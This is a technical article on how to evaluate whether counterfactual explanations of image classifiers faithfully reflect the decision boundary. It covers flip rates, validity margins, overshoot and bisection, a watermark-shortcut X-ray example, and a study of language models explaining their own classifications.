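# Evaluating whether counterfactual explanations faithfully reflect a classifier's decision boundary

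## Counterfactual explanations and what it means for one to be faithful

A counterfactual explanation explains a machine-learning model's decision by showing a changed version of the input for which the model would decide differently. If a credit model turns down an applicant, the explanation might be that the same applicant would get the loan if their monthly spending were ten per cent lower. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to look inside the model to give one.

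A counterfactual explanation for an image classifier is a photograph or scan altered until the classifier gives a different answer. A separate method, the explainer, makes the altered image. This separation makes faithfulness a problem, because an explainer that is good at generating images of diseased hearts can produce one whether or not the classifier's output depends on the heart, and a doctor cannot tell from the picture whether it does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst outcome, because the judge believes the explanation.

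### One X-ray and two features

A classifier f takes an input x and returns f(x), the probability it assigns to a given class. With two classes, it usually predicts that class when f(x) exceeds 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction switches, here those with f(x) = 0.5.

Imagine a classifier that uses two features of a chest X-ray to decide whether the heart is enlarged. This is a simplification, since real image classifiers work from many thousands of pixel values. The first feature is the cardiothoracic ratio, which *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model* defines as the sum of the heart's largest left and right diameters divided by the greatest width of the chest cavity. The second is the brightness m of a hospital's name in the corner of the image, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully bright). *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes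 a COVID-19 dataset in which most of the positive X-rays come from a hospital specialising in pneumonia and carry its name as a watermark, so a model could reach very high accuracy by detecting the watermark. In our example, most of the X-rays showing an enlarged heart likewise come from a cardiac hospital and carry its name.

Let h be the ratio's distance from 0.50 in steps of 0.05, so that a ratio of 0.45 gives h = −1. The classifier is a logistic one, which adds up weighted features into a score s and squeezes the score into a probability:

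f(h, m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = 0.2h + 6m − 3.

A patient with a ratio of 0.45 and no marker has a score of −3.2 and a probability of 0.04, so the classifier outputs "not enlarged". The decision boundary is the straight line 0.2h + 6m = 3. Brightening the marker to 0.54 moves this patient across the boundary. With no marker, h would have to reach 15, a ratio of 1.25, which would mean a heart wider than the chest, so in practice the classifier detects the marker.

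A counterfactual for this patient is a version of the X-ray changed to show what would turn the decision into "enlarged". Three further terms describe the quality of such an image. The first, closeness, is how little the image differs from the original under a chosen distance. The closest counterfactual here leaves the heart almost unchanged and raises the marker to just over 0.53.

Plausibility is the degree to which a counterfactual resembles real data of the target class. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a plausible counterfactual as a draw from p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of inputs in the target class y⁺. (Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people.) The closest counterfactual has low plausibility, since real X-rays of enlarged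 hearts mostly show a wide heart and a fully bright marker.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier changes its decision without a meaningful change in content. Such inputs are much easier to construct from thousands of pixels than from two readable features, because small changes to many pixels add up. For example, a linear score might use 50,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and weights that average 0.01 in absolute value. Shifting every pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of its range, in the direction that its weight favours would raise the score by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5. That would take a patient's predicted probability from 0.04 to 0.86. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples from true counterfactuals on the grounds that they exploit fragile features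 of the model and leave human-understandable concepts unchanged, though researchers dispute how sharp this distinction is.

### How explainers make counterfactuals

The oldest method searches on the input itself. It follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's output fastest. Altmeyer and colleagues restate the procedure of Wachter and colleagues as a minimisation of

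loss(f(x′), y⁺) + λ · cost(x′).

The loss is large while the output for the candidate x′ is far from the target, the distance term grows as x′ moves away from the original, and λ balances the two. The explainer computes the gradient, takes a small step, and repeats until the decision changes. In the example, the loss gradient is thirty times as large for the marker as for the heart, because their weights are 6 and 0.2. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) point out in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that the same search on raw pixels tends to produce adversarial noise.

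One remedy is to search over the inputs of a generative model instead of over pixels. A generative model is a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data, and many such models build an image g(z) from a short list of numbers z, the latent code. The explainer changes the code to z′, and the model turns it into a new image g(z′). Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, write the objective as loss(f(g(z′)), y⁺) + λ · d(g(z), g(z′)), where d is a distance between images. The gradient runs from the classifier back through the generative model to the code. Because g mostly produces images like those in its training data, this largely removes patterns of pixel noise. TraCE, the explainer in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, applies this approach to chest X-rays, compressing each image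 into 100 numbers and moving it from "normal" towards "abnormal" in that space.

Both searches start afresh for every image. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a generator once, against one particular classifier. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator draws images while another network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The explainer takes an image x and a requested change δ in the classifier's output f(x). The classifier stays fixed while training penalises the generator when the discriminator identifies its image as artificial, when the classifier's output for that image misses f(x) + δ, and when the reverse change fails to restore the original. A user can then vary δ and watch the image cross the decision boundary. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) applies a related method, StylEx, to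 chest X-rays, with a latent space specific to the classifier.

Many recent explainers are based on diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. To make a counterfactual, the explainer typically adds noise to the original image, then removes it while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. Explainers differ in how they use the gradient. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes DiME and DVCE as encoding the image once and then updating that encoding under the classifier's guidance. It describes ACE as re-encoding the current image at every iteration and filtering the gradient through the noising and denoising to avoid adversarial directions. TIME, by Jeanneret and colleagues, uses no gradient. It teaches the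 text-to-image model Stable Diffusion a new word for each class, using the images that the classifier assigned to that class, and then redraws the original with the target class's word.

Gradient search on the input needs only the classifier and a distance measure. Latent search, trained generators and diffusion all add a second model that has learned from data what images look like. Altmeyer and colleagues describe this as moving the task of learning realistic explanations from the classifier to a surrogate. Singla and colleagues defend this, arguing that an explanation should depend on the data as well as the classifier because unnatural perturbations are of little use to a physician.

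This drawback appears when the two models have learned different things from the same images. In the example, a generative model trained on the hospital's X-rays would have learned that bright markers and wide hearts occur together. Changing the latent code to brighten the marker is then likely to widen the heart too, although the classifier hardly responds to the heart. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) call such changes entangled and give the example of portraits in which hair colour and gender change together.

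It is hard to avoid the second model entirely. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that explainers with their own encoders and generators neglect the classifier's feature space and boundaries. Their method, Mirror-CFE, takes the classifier's internal features for an image and moves them directly across the boundary. But it needs a generator to turn the moved features back into an image, and it trains that generator against a discriminator on real images, so the last step still uses information from outside the classifier. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, drop the classifier instead. They compare two sets of images, such as healthy people and patients, and swap only the factors specific to each set, arguing that classifiers pass their shortcuts on to their counterfactuals. That is a sensible reason for someone studying the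 disease, but someone auditing the classifier is trying to find those shortcuts.

### Three claims under one word

In the weakest sense, a counterfactual is faithful if the classifier assigns the new image to the target class. This property is usually called validity. Zhou and colleagues note that it is easy to satisfy, since a training example that already has the target prediction is valid, and so is an adversarial input. In the example, an explainer could return another patient's X-ray from the files. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that if "fidelity" means agreement with the classifier's predictions, every valid counterfactual has full fidelity, because the classifier supplied the prediction. Fidelity in that sense cannot be used to rank one valid counterfactual above another.

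A stronger claim is that a graded sequence of images tracks the classifier's output. An explainer asked for probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 should return images for which the classifier gives about those values. One that returns the same image, with an output of 0.73, for requests of 0.6 and 0.9 changes the decision both times but misrepresents how the classifier responds. This matters whenever people watch the change unfold. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), radiologists see an animation that removes the feature behind the prediction step by step, and viewers will naturally assume that the classifier's output changes at the same pace as the images.

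The third claim, about content, is that the changes in the image are those the classifier has learned to associate with the class. Most people probably interpret a counterfactual this way. For example, someone who sees the heart grow as the decision switches concludes that the classifier's decision depends on heart size.

The logistic classifier shows how that conclusion can be wrong even when the counterfactual is valid. Suppose an explainer with a generative model returns an X-ray with a ratio of 0.60 and a marker at 0.6. The last two rows of the table each undo one of the explainer's changes.

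| Image | Cardiothoracic ratio | Marker | Classifier's output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0 | 0.04 | not enlarged |
| Counterfactual | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.73 | enlarged |
| Wide heart only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.07 | not enlarged |
| Marker only | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.60 | enlarged |

The counterfactual changes the decision, and it looks like a textbook case of an enlarged heart with a faint lettered marker in the corner. Enlarging the heart accounts for most of the visible change, but on its own it only moves the output from 0.04 to 0.07. Adding the marker alone would have changed the decision.

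A counterfactual can produce the requested outputs and still mislead the viewer about what drives them. Suppose the ratio goes from 0.50 to 0.55 to 0.60 while the marker's brightness goes from 0.13 to 0.47 to 0.80. The classifier's outputs are then very nearly the requested 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The viewer sees the heart grow, but the brighter marker causes most of the change in output. A counterfactual can also change the right feature without reaching the boundary. For example, brightening the marker to 0.5 and leaving the heart alone gives an output of only 0.45.

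Researchers who treat faithfulness as a claim about an explanation's content define it in different ways. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful to the degree that it is consistent with what the model has learned about the data. They make this precise by treating the classifier as an energy-based model, which implies its own distribution of inputs for each class. Chowdhury and colleagues use the same wording and take "what the classifier has learned" to mean its features and boundaries. Bender and colleagues (2026) instead require the change from the original to the counterfactual to be perpendicular to the local decision boundary, so that the cosine of the angle between the change and the boundary's normal is close to 1 in absolute value.

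For the wide-hearted counterfactual above, that cosine is 0.23, but the value depends on the units. If the ratio is measured in steps of 0.5 rather than 0.05, the same change to the same X-ray has a cosine of 0.99. The condition is therefore meaningful only in a space whose scales are meaningful, and it is doubtful that pixel space qualifies. Bender and colleagues use proxy measures on real images rather than testing the condition directly. Undoing the changes one by one, as in the table, gives the same answer in any units, but someone must be able to name the features and alter them separately.

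The definitions also differ on realism. Bender and colleagues require a faithful counterfactual to be realistic, and require images very near it to receive the same class. For Altmeyer and colleagues, a faithful counterfactual is only as plausible as the classifier permits. A narrow heart under a bright marker would accurately show what the example classifier has learned, even though it might look odd to a radiologist. Bender and colleagues concede much of this in their 2025 paper, where they hold that a poor image that correctly reveals the classifier's features is worth more than a fine image that does not.

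Running the classifier on the finished images is enough to check whether a counterfactual changes the decision or whether a sequence tracks the output. Checking the claim about content requires independent knowledge of what the classifier has learned. Here, that knowledge comes from the two weights, 0.2 and 6. A deep network has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them what it has learned.

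## Validity: whether a counterfactual crosses the decision boundary, and how far

Running the classifier on the finished counterfactual x′ shows whether the decision has changed. The flip rate is the share of attempted counterfactuals that pass this check. The check must come after the last edit to the image. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) point out that the diffusion explainer ACE finishes by repainting parts of the image without guidance from the classifier, so the decision can switch back then.

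### Four scores for the same images

The flip rate treats a counterfactual at 0.51 and one at 0.99 alike, so papers often add a score that uses the probabilities. Mean target confidence is the average probability that the classifier gives the target class after the change. The mean absolute change in confidence is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)|. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, which applies their progressive-exaggeration method to chest X-rays, use a stricter count. Their validity score is the share of images for which

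|f(x) − f(x′)| > τ,

and they set the margin τ at 0.8.

Suppose an explainer tries to turn five X-rays from "not enlarged" to "enlarged".

| X-ray | Output before | Output after | Change | Decision flips | Change exceeds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 | yes | no |
| C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes | no |
| D | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | yes | no |
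| E | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | no | no |

The flip rate is 0.80, the mean target confidence 0.66, the mean absolute change 0.51 and the validity score 0.20. The prediction for X-ray B changes from a fairly confident "not enlarged" to a confident "enlarged", but the change does not exceed the 0.8 margin. Any change above 0.8 must start below 0.2 and end above 0.8, or the reverse, so every image that passes has also flipped. The confidence an X-ray must reach depends on where it starts. An X-ray that starts at 0.01 must end above 0.81, and one that starts at 0.19 must end above 0.99.

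Singla and colleagues call their score "CV", for counterfactual validity. In prose they describe it as the fraction of explanations that flip the decision, which is the plain flip rate, but their formula includes the margin. On the five X-rays above, the plain flip rate is 0.80, while the formula gives 0.20. Anyone comparing CV scores from different papers should first check that the formulas match.

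The mean absolute change is hard to interpret on its own. For one set of chest X-rays, where the classifier detects chest drains, Weng and colleagues report a mean absolute change of about 0.25 for the explainer DiME, but no flip rate. The classifier's output could have risen from 0 to 1 for a quarter of the images and stayed the same for the rest, or it could have risen from 0.40 to 0.65 for every image, in which case all of them flipped.

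### Which attempts count

Singla and colleagues test only X-rays that the classifier puts below 0.2 or above 0.8. Their margin more or less requires this, since an X-ray at 0.30 can rise by at most 0.70 and could never pass. In the table, the restriction removes X-ray D, which raises the validity score from 1/5 to 1/4 but lowers the flip rate from 4/5 to 3/4, because D started close to the boundary and was easy to flip. The restriction also leaves out borderline patients, for whom a doctor may most want an explanation.

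Leaving out failed attempts makes the results look better. Without X-ray E, the flip rate is 100 per cent by construction, and the mean target confidence rises from 0.66 to 0.76. Papers do not always state whether they leave out failures, but readers can sometimes infer it from the reported figures. *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers that sort scanned documents into types such as letter, email and memo. For one classifier, it reports that an earlier diffusion explainer, LDCE, has a flip rate of 81.62 per cent and a mean confidence of 97.84 per cent. In the 18.38 per cent of attempts that failed, the target was not the most probable class, so its probability was at most 0.5. The mean target confidence over all attempts could therefore not exceed 81.62 + 18.38 × 0.5, or about 90.8 per cent. The published figure must either leave out the failures or measure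 something other than the target's probability.

With more than two classes, an image can leave its original class without reaching the target. Weng and colleagues count only images that end up in the target class. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, word their flip rate more loosely, as the proportion of samples whose predicted class changes. Some of their tests use a classifier for ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes. If an explainer tried to turn a sorrel horse into a zebra and the classifier labelled the result an ox, only the looser count would include it. Such an outcome is realistic, since Cao and colleagues show a point in a toy problem crossing a third class's region on its way from one class to another.

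### Recent flip rates

Explainers published in 2025 have reported flip rates above 95 per cent on many of their tests. CECAS, from Qiao and colleagues, follows the classifier's gradient while penalising changes to features that a separate network has marked as spurious. LeapFactual, from Cao and colleagues, changes an image's latent code in small "leaps". Each leap moves the code part of the way towards random noise, which removes information about the current class, and then back under the target class's label.

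| Explainer | Images | Classifier | Flip rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVCE | Business documents, 16 types | ResNet-50 | 84.5% | Saifullah and colleagues |
| DocVCE | The same documents | ConvNeXt-B | 98.6% | Saifullah and colleagues |
| DocVCE | The same documents | DiT-B | 99.1% | Saifullah and colleagues |
| ACE | CelebA-HQ faces, smiling or not | DenseNet-121 | 77.5% | Qiao and colleagues |
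| DiME | The same task | DenseNet-121 | 90.0% | Qiao and colleagues |
| CECAS | The same task | DenseNet-121 | 97.9% | Qiao and colleagues |
| CECAS | ImageNet, cougar and cheetah | ResNet-50 | 100% | Qiao and colleagues |
| LeapFactual | Handwritten digits | Small neural network | 98.7% | Cao and colleagues |

In the document tests, the flip rate ranges from 84.5 to 99.1 per cent even though only the classifier differs, so a flip rate describes an explainer together with a classifier. The choice of target also matters. Saifullah and colleagues pick each target from the five document types most similar to the original, which presumably makes flipping easier than a random choice would.

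ACE's results also vary widely. In 2023, Weng and colleagues measured a flip rate of 97.6 per cent for ACE on the same smiling task, with smaller images and the same type of classifier. Changing how ACE penalises distance lowered the rate to 84.3 per cent.

Some of these percentages probably come from few images. All six ImageNet flip rates that Qiao and colleagues report are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests around 30 test images per pair of classes. If so, CECAS beat ACE on Persian and Egyptian cats (83.3 against 80.0 per cent) by one image.

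### Why a high flip rate is weak evidence

Every explainer in the table uses the classifier's outputs or gradients to generate counterfactuals. LeapFactual, for instance, keeps updating the input until the decision changes. A high flip rate therefore mostly shows that the search succeeded in changing the decision. An adversarial search would score just as well, because the tiny shift to 50,000 pixels in the earlier example also counts as a flip.

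Weng and colleagues describe a related failure in diffusion explainers. A half-finished image can be so unlike the classifier's training data that the prediction flips early, and the guidance stops before the image has changed in any way a person would recognise. In one example, where ACE was supposed to make a face smile, the result looks natural but has no noticeable smile.

A low flip rate can be more informative than a high one, at least when the reason for it is clear. Qiao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty that keeps CECAS from changing spurious features. The flip rate fell as the penalty increased, and they infer that shortcuts had produced many of the earlier flips. They regard the stricter counterfactuals as better explanations. I think they are better for someone who wants to see what really distinguishes the classes, but worse for an audit. With the X-ray classifier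 that relies on a hospital's marker, an explainer that may not change the marker would almost never flip the decision. These failures would be good evidence that the classifier depends on the marker, but the few counterfactuals that did flip the decision would reveal little about how the classifier normally decides.

Testing counterfactuals on a second classifier gives a score that the search did not optimise. Cao and colleagues trained one classifier on a fifth of a set of galaxy photographs and another on all of them, with test accuracies of about 81 and 85 per cent. They then used LeapFactual to make counterfactuals for the weaker classifier, which assigned the target class to 98 per cent of them. The stronger classifier did so for only 47 per cent. Adding an "injection" stage, which strengthens the target class's features after the decision has switched, raised the stronger classifier's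 figure to 82 per cent, while the weaker one's fell slightly to 96.

Cao and colleagues conclude that injection brings the images closer to the true boundary between the galaxy types. This is useful for making training data: adding the injected images to the small training set raised accuracy from 81.1 to 82.4 per cent, while adding the plain ones lowered it to 79.7. For an audit of the weaker classifier, however, the 47 per cent is not a defect. An image just past its boundary need not be past the stronger classifier's, and moving the image further makes it harder to see where the weaker classifier switches. (Retraining the classifier and testing again is more useful for detecting adversarial changes.)

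### How far the image has moved

Common closeness measures for images include L1, L2 and LPIPS. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixel values. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so it gives more weight to large changes in a few pixels. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal features, using a comparison fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Despite the name, a higher LPIPS value means the images are less alike.

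These numbers are rarely comparable between papers. Saifullah and colleagues report L1 distances in the thousands and Weng and colleagues report values around 0.1, most likely because the former sum the pixel differences and the latter average them. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a meaningful change. The adversarial shift above has an average L1 distance of 0.01 per pixel, smaller than that of many visible edits.

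Cao and colleagues applied LeapFactual to 1,024 generated faces. The classifier was CLIP, a model that matches images to text, which labeled each image "Smiling Face" or "Face". They also measured LPIPS between randomly paired images as a point of reference.

| Leaps allowed | Accuracy | LPIPS from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.706 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.171 |
| 15 | 0.982 | 0.176 |
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.180 |
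| Randomly paired faces | – | 0.555 |

"Accuracy" here means the flip rate, the share of counterfactuals that CLIP assigns to the target class, not how often CLIP classifies real faces correctly. The flip rate rises from about 71 to 99 per cent as the average distance between the counterfactuals and their originals increases. Even the counterfactuals in the last row are only about a third as far from their originals as a random face is.

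The average distance rises by only 0.031, but this is somewhat misleading because it combines faces that were easy to flip with faces that were harder. According to Cao and colleagues, the leaps have no further effect once an image reaches the target class, so the faces that had flipped within five leaps should have stayed where they were. The other 29 per cent or so would then account for the whole increase, moving an average of roughly 0.1, which is substantial on a scale where random faces are 0.555 apart.

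### Overshoot, and how to find the boundary

A counterfactual's distance from the original depends on how far away the boundary is and on the overshoot, which is how far past the boundary the counterfactual lies. A counterfactual with a target-class probability of 0.99 shows that the boundary lies somewhere between it and the original, but not where.

Explainers differ in how far past the boundary they are designed to go. In the 2023 tests on smiling faces, ACE and DiME had almost the same flip rate, 97.6 and 97.2 per cent, but ACE changed the classifier's confidence by 0.72 on average and DiME by 0.82. Weng and colleagues explain that ACE only needs to cross the boundary, whereas their own FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, keeps maximising the target class's probability. FastDiME's smiles are therefore more obvious. A viewer may well find an obvious smile easier to interpret, but it shows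 less clearly how small a change would have flipped the prediction.

Bisection is a simple way to locate the boundary once a valid counterfactual exists. It tests the point halfway between the original and the counterfactual, keeps the half whose ends still get different decisions, and repeats. For the patient with a ratio of 0.45 and no marker, a counterfactual that adds a marker at full brightness and leaves the heart unchanged raises the classifier's output from 0.04 to 0.94. At a brightness of 0.5 the output is 0.45, so the boundary is higher. At 0.75 it is 0.79, so the boundary is lower. Brightnesses of 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.53125 give 0.63, 0.54 and 0.497. After these five runs of the classifier, we know the boundary lies between 0.531 and 0.563, and the exact value is 0.533. The counterfactual's marker was therefore nearly twice as bright as needed to change the decision.

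Real images complicate this in a few ways:

- A pixel-by-pixel blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the classifier may respond to it in ways that have little to do with either photograph. Blending the latent codes, where the explainer has them, gives more natural images.
- If the decision switches several times along the path, bisection finds only one of the crossings.
- The crossing that it finds is the one on this particular path, and a closer one may exist in another direction. The wide-hearted counterfactual from the previous section, for instance, crosses at a ratio of 0.564 and a brightness of 0.46, so the boundary image still shows a much wider heart that contributed little to the change in decision.

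Saifullah and colleagues address the last problem more directly by restoring parts of the original document. Their refinement divides the counterfactual into large patches and replaces each in turn with the same region of the original. If the classifier still predicts the target class and its probability stays within a set limit, the method keeps the original region. Otherwise it splits the patch and tries again, down to squares of 16 by 16 pixels. In one example, the unrefined counterfactual turns a letter into a memo by altering the title, header and signature, but the refinement shows that changing the header alone would have been enough.

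On the business documents with the ConvNeXt-B classifier, refinement reduced the average L1 distance from 7,034 to 1,739 and left the flip rate at 98.6 per cent. Mean confidence fell from 99.8 to 93.5 per cent, as expected when images move back towards the boundary. Saifullah and colleagues write that all such drops stay under their limit of 0.1, but their results include larger ones, such as a fall in mean confidence from 88.0 to 69.0 per cent for ResNet-50 on another document collection. Perhaps the limit applies to each replacement separately, so small losses add up. Saifullah and colleagues also warn that the method may work poorly on natural photographs, which lack the clear division between print and blank page.

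### Language models asked for their own counterfactuals

Measuring overshoot exactly requires finding the closest input that would have changed the decision, and nobody can search every possible image for it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using inputs simple enough to list in full. The researchers asked seven large language models to classify short descriptions in three tasks. One was to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The others were to predict income from age and education, and heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs, and the researchers obtained each model's answer for every one, which gave them its complete decision boundary.

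They then asked each model to change the description so that it would have answered differently, and tested the result in a fresh conversation, where the model could not see its first answer. Here the same model is both the classifier and the explainer. For distance they used Gower's measure, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages over the features. Adding one bedroom, on a scale from one to five, is a quarter of the range of one feature out of four, a distance of 0.0625. The excess distance of a counterfactual x′ is

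d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x* is the closest input that would have flipped the model's decision.

The models nearly always flipped their own decisions when they were not told to keep the change small. OpenAI's o3 did so every time on all three tasks, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease, where 1 is the distance between the two most extreme inputs. When it had to make a cheap house expensive, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset in 46 per cent of cases, with 10,000 square feet and every other feature at its maximum. This answer always flips the decision but requires hardly any knowledge of where the boundary lies. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of the counterfactuals made the smallest possible change.

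When asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision, the models made changes that were too small. Average validity on the income task dropped from 97 to 36 per cent. For o3 it was around 40 per cent, although the counterfactuals that did work had an excess distance of only 0.01 to 0.02. The share that were exactly minimal rose to 14.9 per cent on average, but no model got above 32 per cent on any task.

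That excess distance is low partly because Mayne and colleagues average it over valid counterfactuals only, and a small change is valid only if the original was already close to the boundary. They acknowledge that the measure does not show whether the invalid counterfactuals nearly crossed the boundary.

They also tested several other explanations for the poor results. They tried twenty rewordings of the request and three other distance measures on Llama 3.3 70B, but these made little difference. The model's decision boundary was reasonably stable, since 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Difficulty with the distance measure might explain some of the weaker models' errors, but o3 picked the closest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials.

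A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never explicitly did so, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were a different system. When the researchers told it to predict its own decision at each step, validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. An image explainer that can run the classifier on each candidate does not have this problem.

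All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, so it would be unwise to assume without testing that newer models do better.

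## Whether the classifier gives the output that was requested

A flip rate only requires the output to land on the right side of 0.5. For a graded sequence to track the classifier's output, the explainer must meet every intermediate request as well. If the explainer I takes an image x and a requested probability c, the condition is

f(I(x, c)) ≈ c, for every c between 0 and 1.

Singla and colleagues designed their 2019 explainer around this condition, with c = f(x) + δ for a requested change δ.

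### How the generator learns to take requests

The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal bins. An encoder compresses the image x into a code, and the generator produces the counterfactual from that code and the number of the requested bin, rather than the exact probability. With ten bins, requests for 0.72 and 0.78 both fall in bin 8 and produce the same image, so the classifier's output can match the requested probability c only to within a bin's width.

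During training, the discriminator sees real images paired with the bin of the classifier's output for them, and generated images paired with the bin that the explainer requested. To pass as real, a generated image for bin 8 has to resemble the real images that the classifier puts in bin 8. The discriminator also has to treat the bins as a scale. It turns an image into a list of features φ(x) and scores how well the image fits bin k with

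r(c = k | x) = Σ_{i<k} v_i · φ(x),

where the v_i are learned vectors. The score for bin 8 adds up seven terms, six of which also count towards bin 7, so neighbouring bins have similar scores. If every bin had a separate vector, nothing in the score would make bin 8 more like bin 7 than like bin 1.

The discriminator never runs the classifier on the generated image. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) term does this. It measures the gap between the requested probability p and the obtained probability q:

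KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The term is zero when q equals p and grows quickly as they move apart. For a request of 0.9, an output of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.09, an output of 0.5 gives 0.37, and an output of 0.1 gives 1.76. Training backpropagates the gradient of this penalty through the classifier into the generator.

Two further terms keep the person or patient the same. The reconstruction term sets the requested bin to the one the image already occupies and penalises any pixel difference from the original. The cycle term takes a counterfactual, sets the requested bin back to the original one, and penalises any difference from the original image. In the standard setting, these terms have a hundred times the weight of the others. On the task of making faces younger or older, a face-recognition network matched 72 per cent of the counterfactuals to the original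 person, compared with none when the two terms were left out.

The KL term seems to reduce image quality. On the same task, raising its weight from 0 to 100 worsened the FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 44.9 to 71.2.

The 2022 chest X-ray version by Singla and colleagues keeps this structure, with ten bins. It measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which changes the size of the penalties but not where they reach zero. Its main addition is a stricter reconstruction term. Losing a small object barely changes a plain pixel difference, so the new term averages the error separately within each anatomical region and also penalises changes in the output of a network that detects foreign objects. With this term, the detector still found the pacemaker in 52 per cent of counterfactuals, compared with 40 per cent with the plain difference. For other hardware, the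 figures were 63 and 32 per cent. The detector is only about 80 per cent accurate, but many devices still apparently disappear, and a viewer could take a missing pacemaker for part of the explanation.

### Ten requests for every X-ray

In the 2019 tests, Singla and colleagues explained a classifier for smiling and for age using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They also explained decisions about cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) using CheXpert, which contains 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,000 patients. For each task they generated series of counterfactuals from a wide range of starting images and plotted the classifier's output against the requested output. They described the agreement as almost perfect for age and weaker for smiling and cardiomegaly, which they called more challenging classification problems. They judged this from the plots and gave no summary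 figure.

The 2022 study used images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 chest X-rays. The classifier was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained on 198,000 of these X-rays. Singla and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of three findings: cardiomegaly, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and oedema (fluid in them). They chose the training images so that each of the ten bins held 2,500 to 3,000 X-rays. Otherwise the middle bins would have been nearly empty, because a confident classifier scores most images near 0 or 1.

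The test has four steps:

1. Sort the test X-rays into five groups by the classifier's original output.
2. Generate ten counterfactuals for each X-ray, one per bin.
3. Run the classifier on all of them and average the outputs within each group for each request.
4. Plot these averages against the requested outputs, with one line per group.

For a perfect explainer, all five lines would lie on the diagonal, where the obtained output equals the requested one. The grouping reveals when an explainer moves every image only part of the way. Suppose the request is 0.5, and X-rays that start at 0.1 reach 0.3 while those that start at 0.9 come down to 0.7. The average over both groups is 0.5, but the separate lines show that neither group reached it.

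Singla and colleagues report lines that rise parallel to the diagonal. This is good evidence that requesting a higher output produces a higher output from any starting point. It is weaker evidence that the outputs match the requested values, because a line 0.2 above the diagonal is also parallel to it.

The averages can also match a request when the individual outputs don't. If the request is 0.7 and the classifier returns 1 for seven out of ten X-rays and 0 for the other three, the average is 0.7, but no single output is close to it. The study's validity score, with its 0.8 margin, does count individual images, but only for requests of 0 or 1, not for those in between. The explainer passed for 91 per cent of X-rays for cardiomegaly, 97 per cent for effusion and 98 per cent for oedema. CycleGAN, which translates between normal and abnormal X-rays without consulting the classifier, passed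 for between 43 and 57 per cent.

### Turning the plot into numbers

Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, compare requested and obtained outputs image by image. Their GdVAE is a classifier that produces its own counterfactuals. It compresses an image into a latent code z and classifies the code with a linear score w · z + b. Because the score is linear, a formula gives the change that any request calls for:

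z′ = z + κw, with κ = (log(c/(1 − c)) − w · z − b) / (w · w).

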